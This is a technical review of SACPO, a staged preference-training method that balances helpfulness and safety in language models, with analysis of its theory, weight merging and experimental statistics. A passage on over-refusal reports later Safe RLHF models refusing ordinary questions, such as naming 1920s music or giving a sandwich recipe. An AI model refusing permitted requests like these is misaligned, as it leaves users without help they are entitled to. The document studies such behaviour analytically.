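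A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty smaller, so the model has to change more to fit the same comparison. If one answer is 2 points safer than another, the log-odds between them have to shift by $2\lambda/\beta$ to reach the exact solution. In the helpfulness-first experiments, Wachi and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ and second-stage penalties from 0.1 down to 0.01, so $\lambda$ ran from 1 to 10 and the required shift from 20 to 200. Training for a few passes over the data may well stop short of a shift of 200.

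Because SACPO trains in separate stages, the helpfulness and safety datasets can have different prompts and different kinds of labels. MODPO and C-DPO, by contrast, need answers with information about both goals and the same kind of loss for each goal. A developer using SACPO can also test the model after the first stage and fix any problems before starting the second.

Many public models have already had preference training, so a developer can skip the first stage and run only the safety stage, using one of these models as $\pi_r$. The original $\beta$ can be unknown, because the second stage uses only the ratio $\beta/\lambda$, which the developer can treat as a single setting.

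Wachi and colleagues say that the same change of reference and penalty is valid for KTO. It certainly gives a usable loss, but the claim of an exact match with joint training is weaker there. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers mark an answer as safe, and the two kinds of label have equal weight. With the reference point $\nu$ held fixed, the average KTO loss on that answer is

$$p+(1-2p)\,\sigma(\hat r-\nu)$$

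where $\hat r$ is the scaled change in the answer's log-probability. If $p$ is above one half, the loss keeps falling as $\hat r$ rises, with no limit. An answer that 60% of labellers call safe and one that 99% call safe therefore have the same ideal treatment, whereas Theorem 1 requires the change to be proportional to the safety score. DPO has the right proportions as long as the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

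### Finding $\lambda$

The theorem applies to the right multiplier $\lambda^{*}$, but SACPO has no procedure for finding it. Wachi and colleagues call this an unresolved issue. In the cleaning-products example, a developer who wants average safety of at least 0.8 needs $\lambda^{*}\approx1.49$, at which the model gives harmful instructions 10% of the time. That calculation used the safety score of every answer, which a developer with only preference labels doesn't have.

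One remedy is to adjust $\lambda$ during training, as Safe RLHF and C-DPO do. Wachi and colleagues decided against this because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy and every new value of $\lambda$ requires more training.

It is possible to find $\lambda^{*}$ before training, at a price. When KL-penalized training reaches its exact solution, the value of the objective is $\beta\log Z_f(x)$ for each prompt. For a given $\lambda$, the best achievable value of the Lagrangian is therefore

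$$D(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta\log Z_{r+\lambda g}(x)\big]-\lambda b$$

and $\lambda^{*}$ is the value that makes $D$ smallest. Because $Z$ is an average over the reference model's answers, a developer can estimate this curve from samples without training any new language model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use duality in this way to reduce the constrained problem to an unconstrained one. But the calculation needs numerical scores for helpfulness and safety, which means training the reward and cost models that SACPO avoids.

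*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) keeps SACPO's two stages but repeats the second in a loop that updates $\lambda$. Its formula for the second stage measures both the new model and the helpful model against the original reference, which cancels to leave the DPO loss above. Du and colleagues criticize SACPO for requiring the optimal multiplier to be known in advance. This is a fair criticism if a developer has a definite safety threshold to meet, but a developer who only wants to see several possible balances can train with several values of $\lambda$ and choose among the results. In the paper's own experiments, the new method did better than SACPO and about as well as P-SACPO, a variant with which Wachi and colleagues try to avoid the search for $\lambda$.

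### P-SACPO

P-SACPO replaces a series of training runs with one. The developer runs the helpfulness stage, then the safety stage with a deliberately too large value $\bar\lambda$. This produces two models, a helpful one with no safety training and an overcautious one. If $\lambda^{*}$ is between 0 and $\bar\lambda$, the desired model should be between these two. The developer looks for it by averaging their weights, with a share $q$ for the cautious model and $1-q$ for the helpful one.

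There is a good reason to expect this to work roughly. Suppose one could average the log-probabilities of whole answers instead of the weights. The cautious model's log-probability for an answer is the helpful model's plus $\bar\lambda g/\beta$, up to a constant for the prompt. The average is then

$$(1-q)\log\pi_r+q\Big(\log\pi_r+\frac{\bar\lambda}{\beta}\,g\Big)=\log\pi_r+\frac{q\bar\lambda}{\beta}\,g$$

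After rescaling, this is exactly the model that SACPO would produce with $\lambda=q\bar\lambda$. In the example, an equal mixture of the helpful model and the $\lambda=2$ model gives 15.2%, 61.8% and 23.0%, the same percentages as training with $\lambda=1$. The average has to be over the logarithms of the probabilities. If the probabilities themselves were averaged, which is the same as choosing one of the two models at random for each answer, the result would give harmful instructions 36% of the time.

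P-SACPO averages neither of these. It averages the networks' weights, and a network's log-probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the two sets of weights and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. To second order, the merged model's log-probability differs from the ideal average by

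$$-\frac{q(1-q)}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

The difference is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1 and greatest when $q$ is 1/2. It also grows with the square of the distance between the two models. A large $\bar\lambda$ makes it more likely that $\lambda^{*}$ is in range, but it also allows the second model to move further from the first, which can increase the difference.

Wachi and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ and a second-stage penalty of 0.01, so $\bar\lambda$ was 10. They tried $q=0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75, which would correspond to $\lambda=2.5$, 5 and 7.5 if averaging weights were the same as averaging log-probabilities. They expect merging to work because both models come from the same SFT model, and earlier studies had found that weight averaging works well for models with a common origin. This support is empirical, and Du and colleagues note that P-SACPO has no theoretical guarantee.

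Running both models at once and averaging their log-probabilities directly would double the computation for every answer. It still wouldn't match the formula exactly, because language models write one token at a time, and averaging and rescaling at each token is not the same as averaging over whole answers. Merging the weights produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than the original. The developer can try another value of $q$ without any training, but still has to measure how safe each mixture is.

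### How far off the result can be

Theorem 1 assumes the developer knows the true scores and the right multiplier. Wachi and colleagues also bound the error when the scores are estimates and the multiplier is a guess $\hat\lambda$. They assume that true helpfulness and true safety are linear functions of a fixed set of features of the prompt and answer, and that neither score exceeds $B$ in absolute value. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the estimated helpfulness of an answer is wrong by at most $e_r(x,y)$ and its estimated safety by at most $e_g(x,y)$. These limits shrink as the dataset includes more comparisons between answers that differ in the relevant features.

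The combined error in an answer's total score is then at most

$$\Gamma(x,y)=e_r(x,y)+\lambda^{*}e_g(x,y)+|\lambda^{*}-\hat\lambda|\,B$$

Suppose the trained model $\hat\pi$ meets the threshold according to the estimated safety scores. Its true average safety $G(\hat\pi)$ can still be below $b$, but by no more than

$$b-G(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\Big[e_g(x,y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Gamma(x,y)\Big)\Big]$$

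The expectation is over the ideal model's answers, so errors on answers it would almost never give have little effect. This is useful because no dataset covers everything a model might write.

The exponential factor is much less reassuring. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\Gamma=0.5$, it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. It arises because scores are exponentiated to turn them into probabilities. Overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its weight by $e^{5}\approx148$, and errors on the other answers can change the total used for rescaling by up to another factor of 148. This is a worst case, and in a real model many errors would partly cancel. But a limit that allows safety to be wrong by thousands of points isn't useful when the scores range over only a few points.

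A poor guess for $\lambda$ is enough to cause this even if the score estimates are almost perfect. If $B=1$ and $\hat\lambda$ is wrong by 0.5, the last term alone makes $\Gamma$ at least 0.5. Wachi and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 10 in the helpfulness-first experiments, so the nearest one could easily have been that far from the right value. Increasing $\beta$ to 1 would reduce the factor to 2.7 but also keep the model much closer to the SFT model.

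Du and colleagues object that the gap between the right multiplier and the one in use can be unbounded. They are right in substance, although Wachi and colleagues assume that both multipliers lie between 0 and an upper limit $\Lambda$, so the gap can't exceed $\Lambda$. This limit comes from the Slater condition, and it can be arbitrarily large if even the most cautious model barely passes the safety threshold.

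The limit on lost helpfulness is looser still. With $R$ for helpfulness minus the KL penalty, it is

$$R(\pi^{*})-R(\hat\pi)\;\le\;-\lambda^{*}b+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\Big[\big(e_r+\hat\lambda B\big)\,e^{2\Gamma/\beta}\Big]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\Big[e^{\Gamma/\beta}\Big]$$

If every estimate is perfect and $\hat\lambda=\lambda^{*}$, then $\hat\pi$ is the ideal model and its loss is zero. But the right-hand side is then $\lambda^{*}(B-b)$, which is usually above zero. In the cleaning-products example, with a threshold of 0.8 and $B=1.5$, the formula allows a loss of about 1.05. More data can't remove this gap, because it comes from how the proof handles $\hat\lambda$.

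The safety result applies only if the estimated average safety meets the threshold. But preference pairs show only differences in safety, a problem that Dai and colleagues solved with separate safe and unsafe labels. Someone using SACPO with DPO therefore needs another source of safety scores to check whether the threshold is met.

Both results allow for errors in the scores and the multiplier, but they assume that training finds $\hat\pi$, the exact solution for the estimated scores. A real network learns from a limited number of answers and stops after a fixed number of updates. If the first stage ends short of $\pi_r$, the second stage starts from the wrong reference and has no helpfulness data to correct it. Looking at constrained methods more broadly, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that methods that alternate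 between updating the model and the multiplier often fail to converge, while non-iterative methods based on duality miss the best solution a real network could represent.

### The same frontier as joint training

The argument for SACPO is that its two steps produce the same model as joint training, so in theory staging can't improve the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the ideal staged models follow the same curve of helpfulness and safety as the ideal joint models. Each of them maximizes $R+\lambda G$ for some $\lambda$, which puts it on the Pareto frontier for $R$ and $G$, and staging doesn't shift that frontier. Its advantage is that it is simpler than joint training, with no reward or cost model and no reinforcement learning.

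However, the curve is fixed only for a given reference model, set of scores and value of $\beta$, and $R$ includes the penalty for drift. Measured without that penalty, helpfulness and safety can both improve when $\beta$ is smaller. In the cleaning-products example, keeping $\lambda=1$ but lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the model give the safe advice almost every time. Average helpfulness rises from 0.96 to 1.00 and average safety from 0.54 to 1.00. So if a staged method drifts further from the SFT model than the method it is compared with, its better results could come from a weaker penalty rather than from staging.

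The problem SACPO solves constrains only average safety, so its solution can still offset unsafe responses to some prompts with very safe responses to others. In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize both SACPO and Safe RLHF for this. They argue that risk-neutral methods offer little protection against rare but potentially catastrophic harmful behavior, and they propose a staged method that takes risk into account.

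If neither staging nor joint training moves the frontier, something else about the training has to change. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the prompts should change, because methods that balance objectives or merge models only make compromises along a fixed frontier.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. Safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated across all the training configurations, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, and optimizing both at once gave another point on the same downward line. The training data included models that scored highly on both, often by simply gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the DPO training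 didn't achieve this combination.

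## What did SACPO's own experiments show?

Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B, the SFT model Dai and colleagues had used for Safe RLHF, so they could compare the two methods directly. Half of their 16 staged models scored higher than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety. But so did a model they had trained for safety alone, and the tests were too small to settle most of the comparisons.

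### How they trained and judged the models

The training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each record has a prompt, two answers, and separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the same pairs could serve both stages. Each stage made three passes through the data and took about an hour on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

Wachi and colleagues compared SACPO mainly with Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, because Dai and colleagues had trained it on the same data. This makes the comparison fairer, but Beaver-v1 is not the best model that Safe RLHF produced, since two more rounds followed with new data.

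Three of the four versions of SACPO trained for helpfulness first, using DPO then DPO, KTO then DPO, or DPO then KTO. The fourth used DPO for both stages but trained for safety first. The first-stage KL penalty was 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. Each version was run with second-stage penalties of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's and gave both a score. A win rate of 50% means that a model did about as well as Alpaca-7B. The researchers tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions. They tested safety on 83 red-team prompts, meant to provoke harmful answers, from the Safe RLHF study.

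Dai and colleagues had not separated their prompts this way. Wachi and colleagues did so because helpfulness is hard to judge on a harmful prompt, where the right response is usually to refuse. If someone asks how to gas a person in a closed room, a judge of helpfulness might rate a refusal below an answer that explains how to do it.

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores are still not fully separate. When GPT-4 judged harmlessness, the researchers told it to give higher scores to answers that follow the user's instructions, and to expect more helpful information from an answer that is already safe. If both answers to a red-team prompt are safe, the more helpful one will probably get the higher harmlessness score.

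The helpfulness scores may also favor long answers. GPT-4 had to consider completeness and depth of explanation, and the instruction to avoid length bias may not have removed it. The published sample answers show that a longer answer is not always more accurate. When asked for extinct species of bear, Alpaca-7B gave a short list that wrongly included the giant panda. After DPO training for helpfulness, the model gave a much longer list that wrongly included polar bears, grizzlies and brown bears. One P-SACPO model described the plight of an apparently invented species, the "Black Market Bear of India".

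### The main results

The table shows win rates against Alpaca-7B. Where a model had two stages, the second-stage penalty was 0.025.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO for safety only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| DPO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| KTO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 72.5% | 78.9% |
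| DPO for helpfulness, then KTO for safety | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| P-SACPO, $q=0.75$ | 76.4% | 76.8% |

Training Alpaca-7B for helpfulness alone made it much more helpful and left its safety about the same. Its safety had little room to fall because the model was already unsafe.

Adding a safety stage with DPO then raised the harmlessness win rate from 49.0% to 80.5% but lowered helpfulness from 79.2% to 68.5%. That drop is more than a third of the first stage's helpfulness gain, though Wachi and colleagues describe losses of this kind as slight.

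The baseline model trained for safety alone had one stage of DPO and no helpfulness rankings, yet it scored slightly higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness and about 12 points higher on harmlessness. Staging therefore can't be the main reason that SACPO beat Safe RLHF on safety. The advantage could come from using DPO instead of PPO, from a weaker KL penalty, or from better tuning. Testing whether staging itself helps would require a model trained with DPO on both goals at once, which the table of win rates doesn't include.

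The full two-stage DPO model was 8 points more helpful than the model given only safety training, and about equally safe. This comparison is a better estimate of the extra stage's effect than the headline comparison with Safe RLHF, which suggests a larger gain.

### Could the lead over Safe RLHF be chance?

Wachi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every response three times and reported the standard deviation of the three win rates. Most of these deviations were about one percentage point or less, and the researchers concluded that the results support their main claims in a statistically meaningful way.

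But the repeated judgements used the same answers to the same prompts. Their spread shows how consistent GPT-4 is, not how much the result might change with another set of prompts. For a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the two-stage DPO model, the formula gives an error of 4.4 points on harmlessness and 4.1 on helpfulness, compared with reported deviations of 0.1 and 0.6. The formula may overstate the error somewhat if GPT-4 often scored two answers equally, because ties make the results less variable.

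The next table applies these errors to each model's lead over Safe RLHF, treating the two win rates as independent. By the usual rule of thumb, a lead of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Helpfulness lead (points) | In standard errors | Harmlessness lead (points) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for safety only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11.9 | 1.8 |
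| DPO then DPO | 8.9 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| KTO then DPO | 12.9 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| P-SACPO, $q=0.75$ | 16.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 1.1 |

The two-stage DPO model was within two standard errors of Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. P-SACPO and the model trained with KTO and then DPO were probably more helpful than Safe RLHF, but no model's lead in harmlessness reached two standard errors. The researchers would have needed about 270 red-team prompts, instead of 83, for a lead of 7.6 points to reach that threshold.

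This calculation is probably too strict, because every model answered the same prompts. Prompts that are easy for one model to win are often easy for another, so some of the error cancels when one win rate is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between two models' results were 0.5, the leads of the two-stage DPO model would rise to 2.1 standard errors for helpfulness and 2.4 for harmlessness. Checking the actual correlation would require the results for each prompt, not just the averages.

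Eight staged models beat Safe RLHF on both scores, which also supports SACPO. However, these results are not independent, because all eight comparisons use the same 212 prompts and the same answers from Beaver-v1. If Beaver-v1 happened to do badly on those prompts, every model compared with it would have looked better. The Elo scores that Wachi and colleagues report also favor SACPO, but they too rely on GPT-4's judgement.

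The standard error also doesn't cover differences between training runs. A second run with the same settings might produce a somewhat better or worse model, and judging the first model three times can't measure that variation.

### Changing the weight on safety

A smaller second-stage penalty means a larger safety multiplier $\lambda$, so it should make the model safer and less helpful. Each cell gives the helpfulness win rate followed by the harmlessness win rate:

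| Safety-stage penalty | $\lambda$ | DPO then DPO | KTO then DPO | DPO then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% / 57.2% | 73.4% / 67.6% | 66.0% / 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 72.2% / 69.7% | 68.1% / 73.0% | 55.6% / 53.0% |
| 0.025 | 4 | 68.5% / 80.5% | 72.5% / 78.9% | 47.9% / 49.1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 62.7% / 79.3% | 59.5% / 85.6% | 49.8% / 45.4% |

With DPO in both stages, the trade-off went as expected until $\lambda$ reached 4. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 lowered helpfulness by about 6 points without measurably improving safety. With KTO first, safety rose with each increase in $\lambda$, but helpfulness fell, rose by 4.4 points, and fell again. That rise is within the margin of error. Wachi and colleagues describe the results as close to a Pareto frontier, which is plausible, but four noisy points aren't enough to locate the frontier.

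These results support the claim that a developer can choose a balance between the two goals by changing $\lambda$, but they don't show how to choose $\lambda$ in advance. The useful values for Alpaca-7B were known only after GPT-4 had judged all four models.

KTO worked for the first stage, helpfulness, but not for the second, safety. After the helpfulness stage alone, KTO gave win rates of 67.8% for helpfulness and 45.8% for harmlessness, and was less effective than DPO. After a safety stage with DPO, the models were about as good as those that had started with DPO. But when KTO was used for the safety stage, none of the four models was measurably safer than Alpaca-7B, and the two with the smallest penalties lost all the helpfulness they had gained.

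Only one of the two combinations of different losses worked, although Wachi and colleagues present their results as support for combining them. They guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training and leave the reason to future work. KTO's weaker theoretical fit with SACPO seems unlikely to explain the whole failure. Poor tuning is another possibility, because they used the same learning rate and number of passes for KTO as for DPO. The failure matters in practice because a developer with only a log of flagged answers would want to use KTO for safety training.

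### Does the order matter?

Only the pair of models with matching penalties can test the prediction that order makes no difference. The table shows that pair and the safety-first model that went most wrong:

| First stage | Second stage | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, penalty 0.1 | Safety, penalty 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety, penalty 0.01 | Helpfulness, penalty 0.1 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
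| Safety, penalty 0.01 | Helpfulness, penalty 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

The matched models differ by 4.5 points in helpfulness and 1.4 in harmlessness, both less than one standard error. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because with so few prompts, a true difference of 10 points could easily have gone undetected.

It is also not certain which result belongs in the second row. The appendix lists two safety-first models with a penalty of 0.05 and none with 0.1, although 0.1 was one of the settings. The last row is presumably the 0.1 model. If the two rows were swapped, the harmlessness score would be 73.8% instead of 80.7%, and the difference between the matched models would still be less than one standard error.

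The failed run is harder to reconcile with the theory. It started from the model trained for safety alone, which had a helpfulness win rate of 60.5%, and trained it for helpfulness with a very weak penalty. A weak penalty should let the model become more helpful, but its win rate fell by almost 18 points, nearly three standard errors. The model became less safe and ended up less helpful than Alpaca-7B. GPT-4's three evaluations of its harmlessness had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, while no other result in the table had one above 1.5.

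Wachi and colleagues treat this as a difference between the two orders, although no helpfulness-first model had matching penalties. The run does show that training can end very far from the exact solution the theorem depends on. The researchers suggest that the model couldn't represent that solution or that DPO failed to find it, but say they have no definitive explanation.

On their conference poster, Wachi and colleagues describe SACPO as computationally efficient and stable. Two hours of training is modest, but this run also weakens the claim of stability. Together with the four runs that ended with KTO, it makes five disappointing results out of 16, so a developer can't assume without testing that the second stage will work.

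### Merging models

For P-SACPO, Wachi and colleagues merged the model trained only for helpfulness with the two-stage DPO model that had $\lambda=10$, giving the two-stage model a share $q$. They compared this with a plain merge of two models trained separately from Alpaca-7B, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

| Merged model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P-SACPO, $q=0.25$ | 79.8% | 54.5% |
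| P-SACPO, $q=0.5$ | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| P-SACPO, $q=0.75$ | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Plain merge, most helpful | 81.6% | 58.8% |
| Plain merge, middle | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Plain merge, safest | 69.4% | 69.0% |

The P-SACPO model with $q=0.75$ has perhaps the best balance of any in the paper. Safety training had raised harmlessness from 49.0% to 79.3% and cut helpfulness from 79.2% to 62.7%. The merged model kept about 92% of the gain in harmlessness, with only 17% of the loss in helpfulness. It was almost 14 points more helpful than the safer of the two models merged to make it, a difference of 2.4 standard errors.

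That result is better than the justification for P-SACPO implies, since $q=0.75$ should roughly match training with $\lambda=7.5$. Direct training with $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=10$ gave helpfulness win rates of 68.5% and 62.7%, so one would expect the merged model's rate to fall between them, but it was 76.4%. At lower values of $q$, the merged model was less safe than expected. With $q=0.5$, which corresponds to $\lambda=5$, its harmlessness was only 65.1%, compared with 80.5% for direct training with $\lambda=4$.

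A developer can move between two models with little compute by changing $q$, but can't tell from $q$ which $\lambda$ the result corresponds to. Wachi and colleagues say that merging lets them find approximately the right $\lambda$. Their results fit better with the simpler view that averaging weights can itself improve the balance, as Lin and colleagues found when they averaged models from before and after preference training.

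Wachi and colleagues also say that P-SACPO outperforms plain merging. This is true of the safer models, where P-SACPO with $q=0.75$ beat both the middle and the safest plain merge on helpfulness and harmlessness. But the most helpful plain merge beat P-SACPO with $q=0.25$ by 1.8 points on helpfulness and 4.3 on harmlessness. Those two differences are well within the margin of error, as are most of P-SACPO's leads in the other comparisons. The clearest difference is in harmlessness, where P-SACPO with $q=0.75$ scored 15 points higher than the middle plain merge, or about 2.1 standard errors.

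The published figures don't allow a comparison at equal proportions. The appendix labels the plain merges 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so at least one label must be wrong.

### Llama 2 and Pythia

To see whether the method works beyond Alpaca-7B, Wachi and colleagues repeated the two DPO stages on two other models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public preference data, then used one part of that data for the helpfulness stage and another for the harmlessness stage. This tests training with separate datasets better than the main experiment did, where both rankings came from the same pairs of answers. They also trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a different architecture, on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

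Helpfulness training made both Llama 2 and Pythia more helpful but much less safe. This did not happen with Alpaca-7B, so these two models show the conflict between helpfulness and safety more clearly. Safety training then made both models much less harmful, while slightly reducing Llama 2's helpfulness and slightly increasing Pythia's.

Both final models were better than their own SFT models on both scores, which suggests that the basic procedure isn't specific to Alpaca-7B. The experiments are less useful for comparing methods, since the only baseline in each case was the SFT model. The settings also differed from those used for Alpaca-7B. Learning rates in the preference stages were between a quarter and a twentieth as high, and the Pythia run used penalties of 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of only 0.5. All these models have about 7 billion parameters,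 and the researchers acknowledge that SACPO may not work as well on much larger ones.

### Safety, refusals and reasoning

A win rate doesn't measure how often a model's answers are safe, because an answer can win by being less harmful than Alpaca-7B's and still be harmful. When asked how to cheat in an exam, the SACPO model with $\lambda=1$ suggested having a friend take it, while the model with $\lambda=10$ advised against cheating. The P-SACPO model with $q=0.75$ refused to help with a computer virus, but when asked how to publish someone's private information online, it warned about consent and then listed steps to consider.

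Wachi and colleagues report only anecdotal evidence on over-refusal. They found that the later Safe RLHF models often refused ordinary questions. Beaver-v2 declined to name music from the 1920s because of copyright, and Beaver-v3 wouldn't give a recipe for a Bolivian sandwich because people make it at home. The SACPO models answered both questions. So did Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF model in the win-rate comparison, so these examples don't help explain SACPO's lead over it.

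A model that refused everything would score badly on the 129 helpfulness prompts, because its refusals would lose to Alpaca-7B's answers. But Wachi and colleagues chose prompts that were unlikely to lead to harmful content, so a model could do well on them and still refuse to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The researchers did not report results on XSTest or OR-Bench, which would have detected this kind of refusal.

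They did not test mathematics, coding or scientific reasoning either, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether SACPO reduces the safety tax.

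## Does a second training stage undo the first?

A safety stage normally makes a model somewhat less helpful, and in theory joint training would reduce helpfulness just as much. The second stage undoes the first only if it reduces helpfulness more than joint training would. Experiments have shown both outcomes, in one case within a single paper.

### Where the theorem stops applying

SACPO's main theorem gives the ideal probabilities for the answers to each prompt separately, so changing them for one prompt has no effect on any other. It also assumes that both stages cover every prompt that matters. In practice, the safety stage trains only on the prompts in its dataset, which may be mostly dangerous requests, and its KL penalty applies only to those prompts. If the model starts to refuse ordinary questions outside the dataset, the training loss stays the same.

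DPO's penalty is loose even on the prompts it covers. DPO never computes the KL divergence, and the penalty acts only through $\beta$, which affects how far apart training pushes the two answers in a pair. If both answers become less likely by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, but answers that aren't in any pair become more likely.

The effect on other prompts comes from shared weights. Suppose training takes one small step on a safety pair with prompt $x$, safer answer $y_w$ and less safe answer $y_l$. Write $\ell(y\mid x)$ for the log-probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For some answer $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$, the step changes this log-probability by roughly

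$$\Delta\ell(y'\mid x')\approx c\,\Big\langle \nabla_\theta\,\ell(y'\mid x'),\;\nabla_\theta\big[\ell(y_w\mid x)-\ell(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big\rangle$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the vector of derivatives with respect to the weights, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is zero when two vectors are perpendicular. The positive number $c$ depends on the learning rate, the penalty and how well the model already orders the pair.

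The inner product would always be zero if the model were a table with separate entries for each prompt, but it is rarely zero in a neural network. Training a model to refuse a request for help gassing someone in a closed room will probably make it more likely to refuse the question about cleaning products, because the prompts share vocabulary and refusals tend to begin the same way.

### Forgetting in supervised and preference training

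In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied a different pair of stages, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They argue that a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting when the two stages use different data.

They prove something narrower. They analyze DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning, with the same number of updates in each, on a simplified model that scores answers from fixed features. For some datasets, the weighted sum of the two losses stays above its minimum by a fixed amount, no matter how long each stage lasts. This holds for any weighting that gives both losses some weight. The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but not how common they are. The second stage they analyze is also ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which has no reference model and no penalty for drift. SACPO's second stage has both, so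 the proof doesn't apply to it.

The proposed remedy is to alternate between the DPO loss and the supervised loss. ALRIGHT picks one at random before each update, with a probability that the developer sets. After $T$ updates, its distance from the best trade-off is at most a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. MAXRIGHT instead weights each loss's distance from its own best value and picks the loss with the larger result.

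They compared these methods on Llama-3-8B, using three weightings for each. The table gives the range of scores. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Training | Win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 57.19–65.62% | 72.68–73.18% |
| Both losses in every update | 81.88–88.42% | 72.29–73.45% |
| ALRIGHT | 85.78–88.28% | 72.65–75.50% |
| MAXRIGHT | 83.75–86.56% | 72.35–74.24% |

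Sequential training did much worse on win rate but only slightly worse on knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) includes a table of earlier studies that rates the forgetting in this study as low, at about 2% on MMLU. Fernando and colleagues say that their methods consistently beat the alternatives on MMLU, but their methods scored lower than sequential training in two of the six comparisons.

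Computing both losses in every update took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while alternating between them added little time. However, SACPO lets a developer test the helpful model before safety training begins, and alternating does not.

### Staged and joint DPO compared

Huang and colleagues tested SACPO's idea more directly in the May 2026 study that introduced MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation). They compared staged and joint DPO training of the same Llama-3 SFT model, using safety prompts from SafeRLHF and ordinary prompts from HelpSteer2, a public helpfulness dataset.

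The model generated 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. The preferred answer in each pair was the safe one with the highest score from a reward model, and the rejected answer was the unsafe one with the lowest score. If every answer was safe, the rejected answer was the safe one with the lowest score.

A moderation model measured harmlessness by judging the answers to AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions. The measure of helpfulness was the win rate on AlpacaEval. The SFT model scores exactly 50% there, so it is evidently the baseline.

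| Training | Answers sampled per prompt | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Safety only | – | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness only | – | 30.00% | 68.32% |
| Staged | 16 | 99.81% | 39.56% |
| Staged | 32 | 97.88% | 34.40% |
| Staged | 64 | 97.50% | 46.39% |
| Joint | 16 | 99.52% | 54.41% |
| Joint | 32 | 99.61% | 53.04% |
| Joint | 64 | 99.42% | 54.33% |

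The staged models were almost always harmless, but they were less helpful than the SFT model, which had no preference training. With the same number of samples, the jointly trained models were 8 to 19 points more helpful than the staged models and about as harmless. This pattern is consistent with excess forgetting. The joint models still kept only 3 to 4 of the 18 points that helpfulness training alone had gained.

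The staged scores also vary by 12 points with no clear trend, which suggests that a single staged run is not very reliable.

The paper's other results look quite different. When Huang and colleagues replaced HelpSteer2 with UltraFeedback, another helpfulness dataset, and took existing answers for the DPO baselines, they got these scores:

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
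| Safety only | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.46% | 77.23% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 75.07% | 62.36% |
| Joint | 56.15% | 71.05% |

Here, training in stages did not make the model worse overall than joint training. Training for safety first gave almost the same helpfulness and harmlessness as joint training. Training for helpfulness first gave a model that was 19 points more harmless and 9 points less helpful than the joint one, which is a different balance between the two.

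The second stage reversed much of the first stage's gain. Helpfulness training removed 78% of the harmlessness that safety training had added, and in the opposite order, safety training removed 55% of the gain in helpfulness. But joint training ended with the same low harmlessness as the safety-first model, so the loss of harmlessness seems to come from conflict between the two datasets rather than from training in stages.

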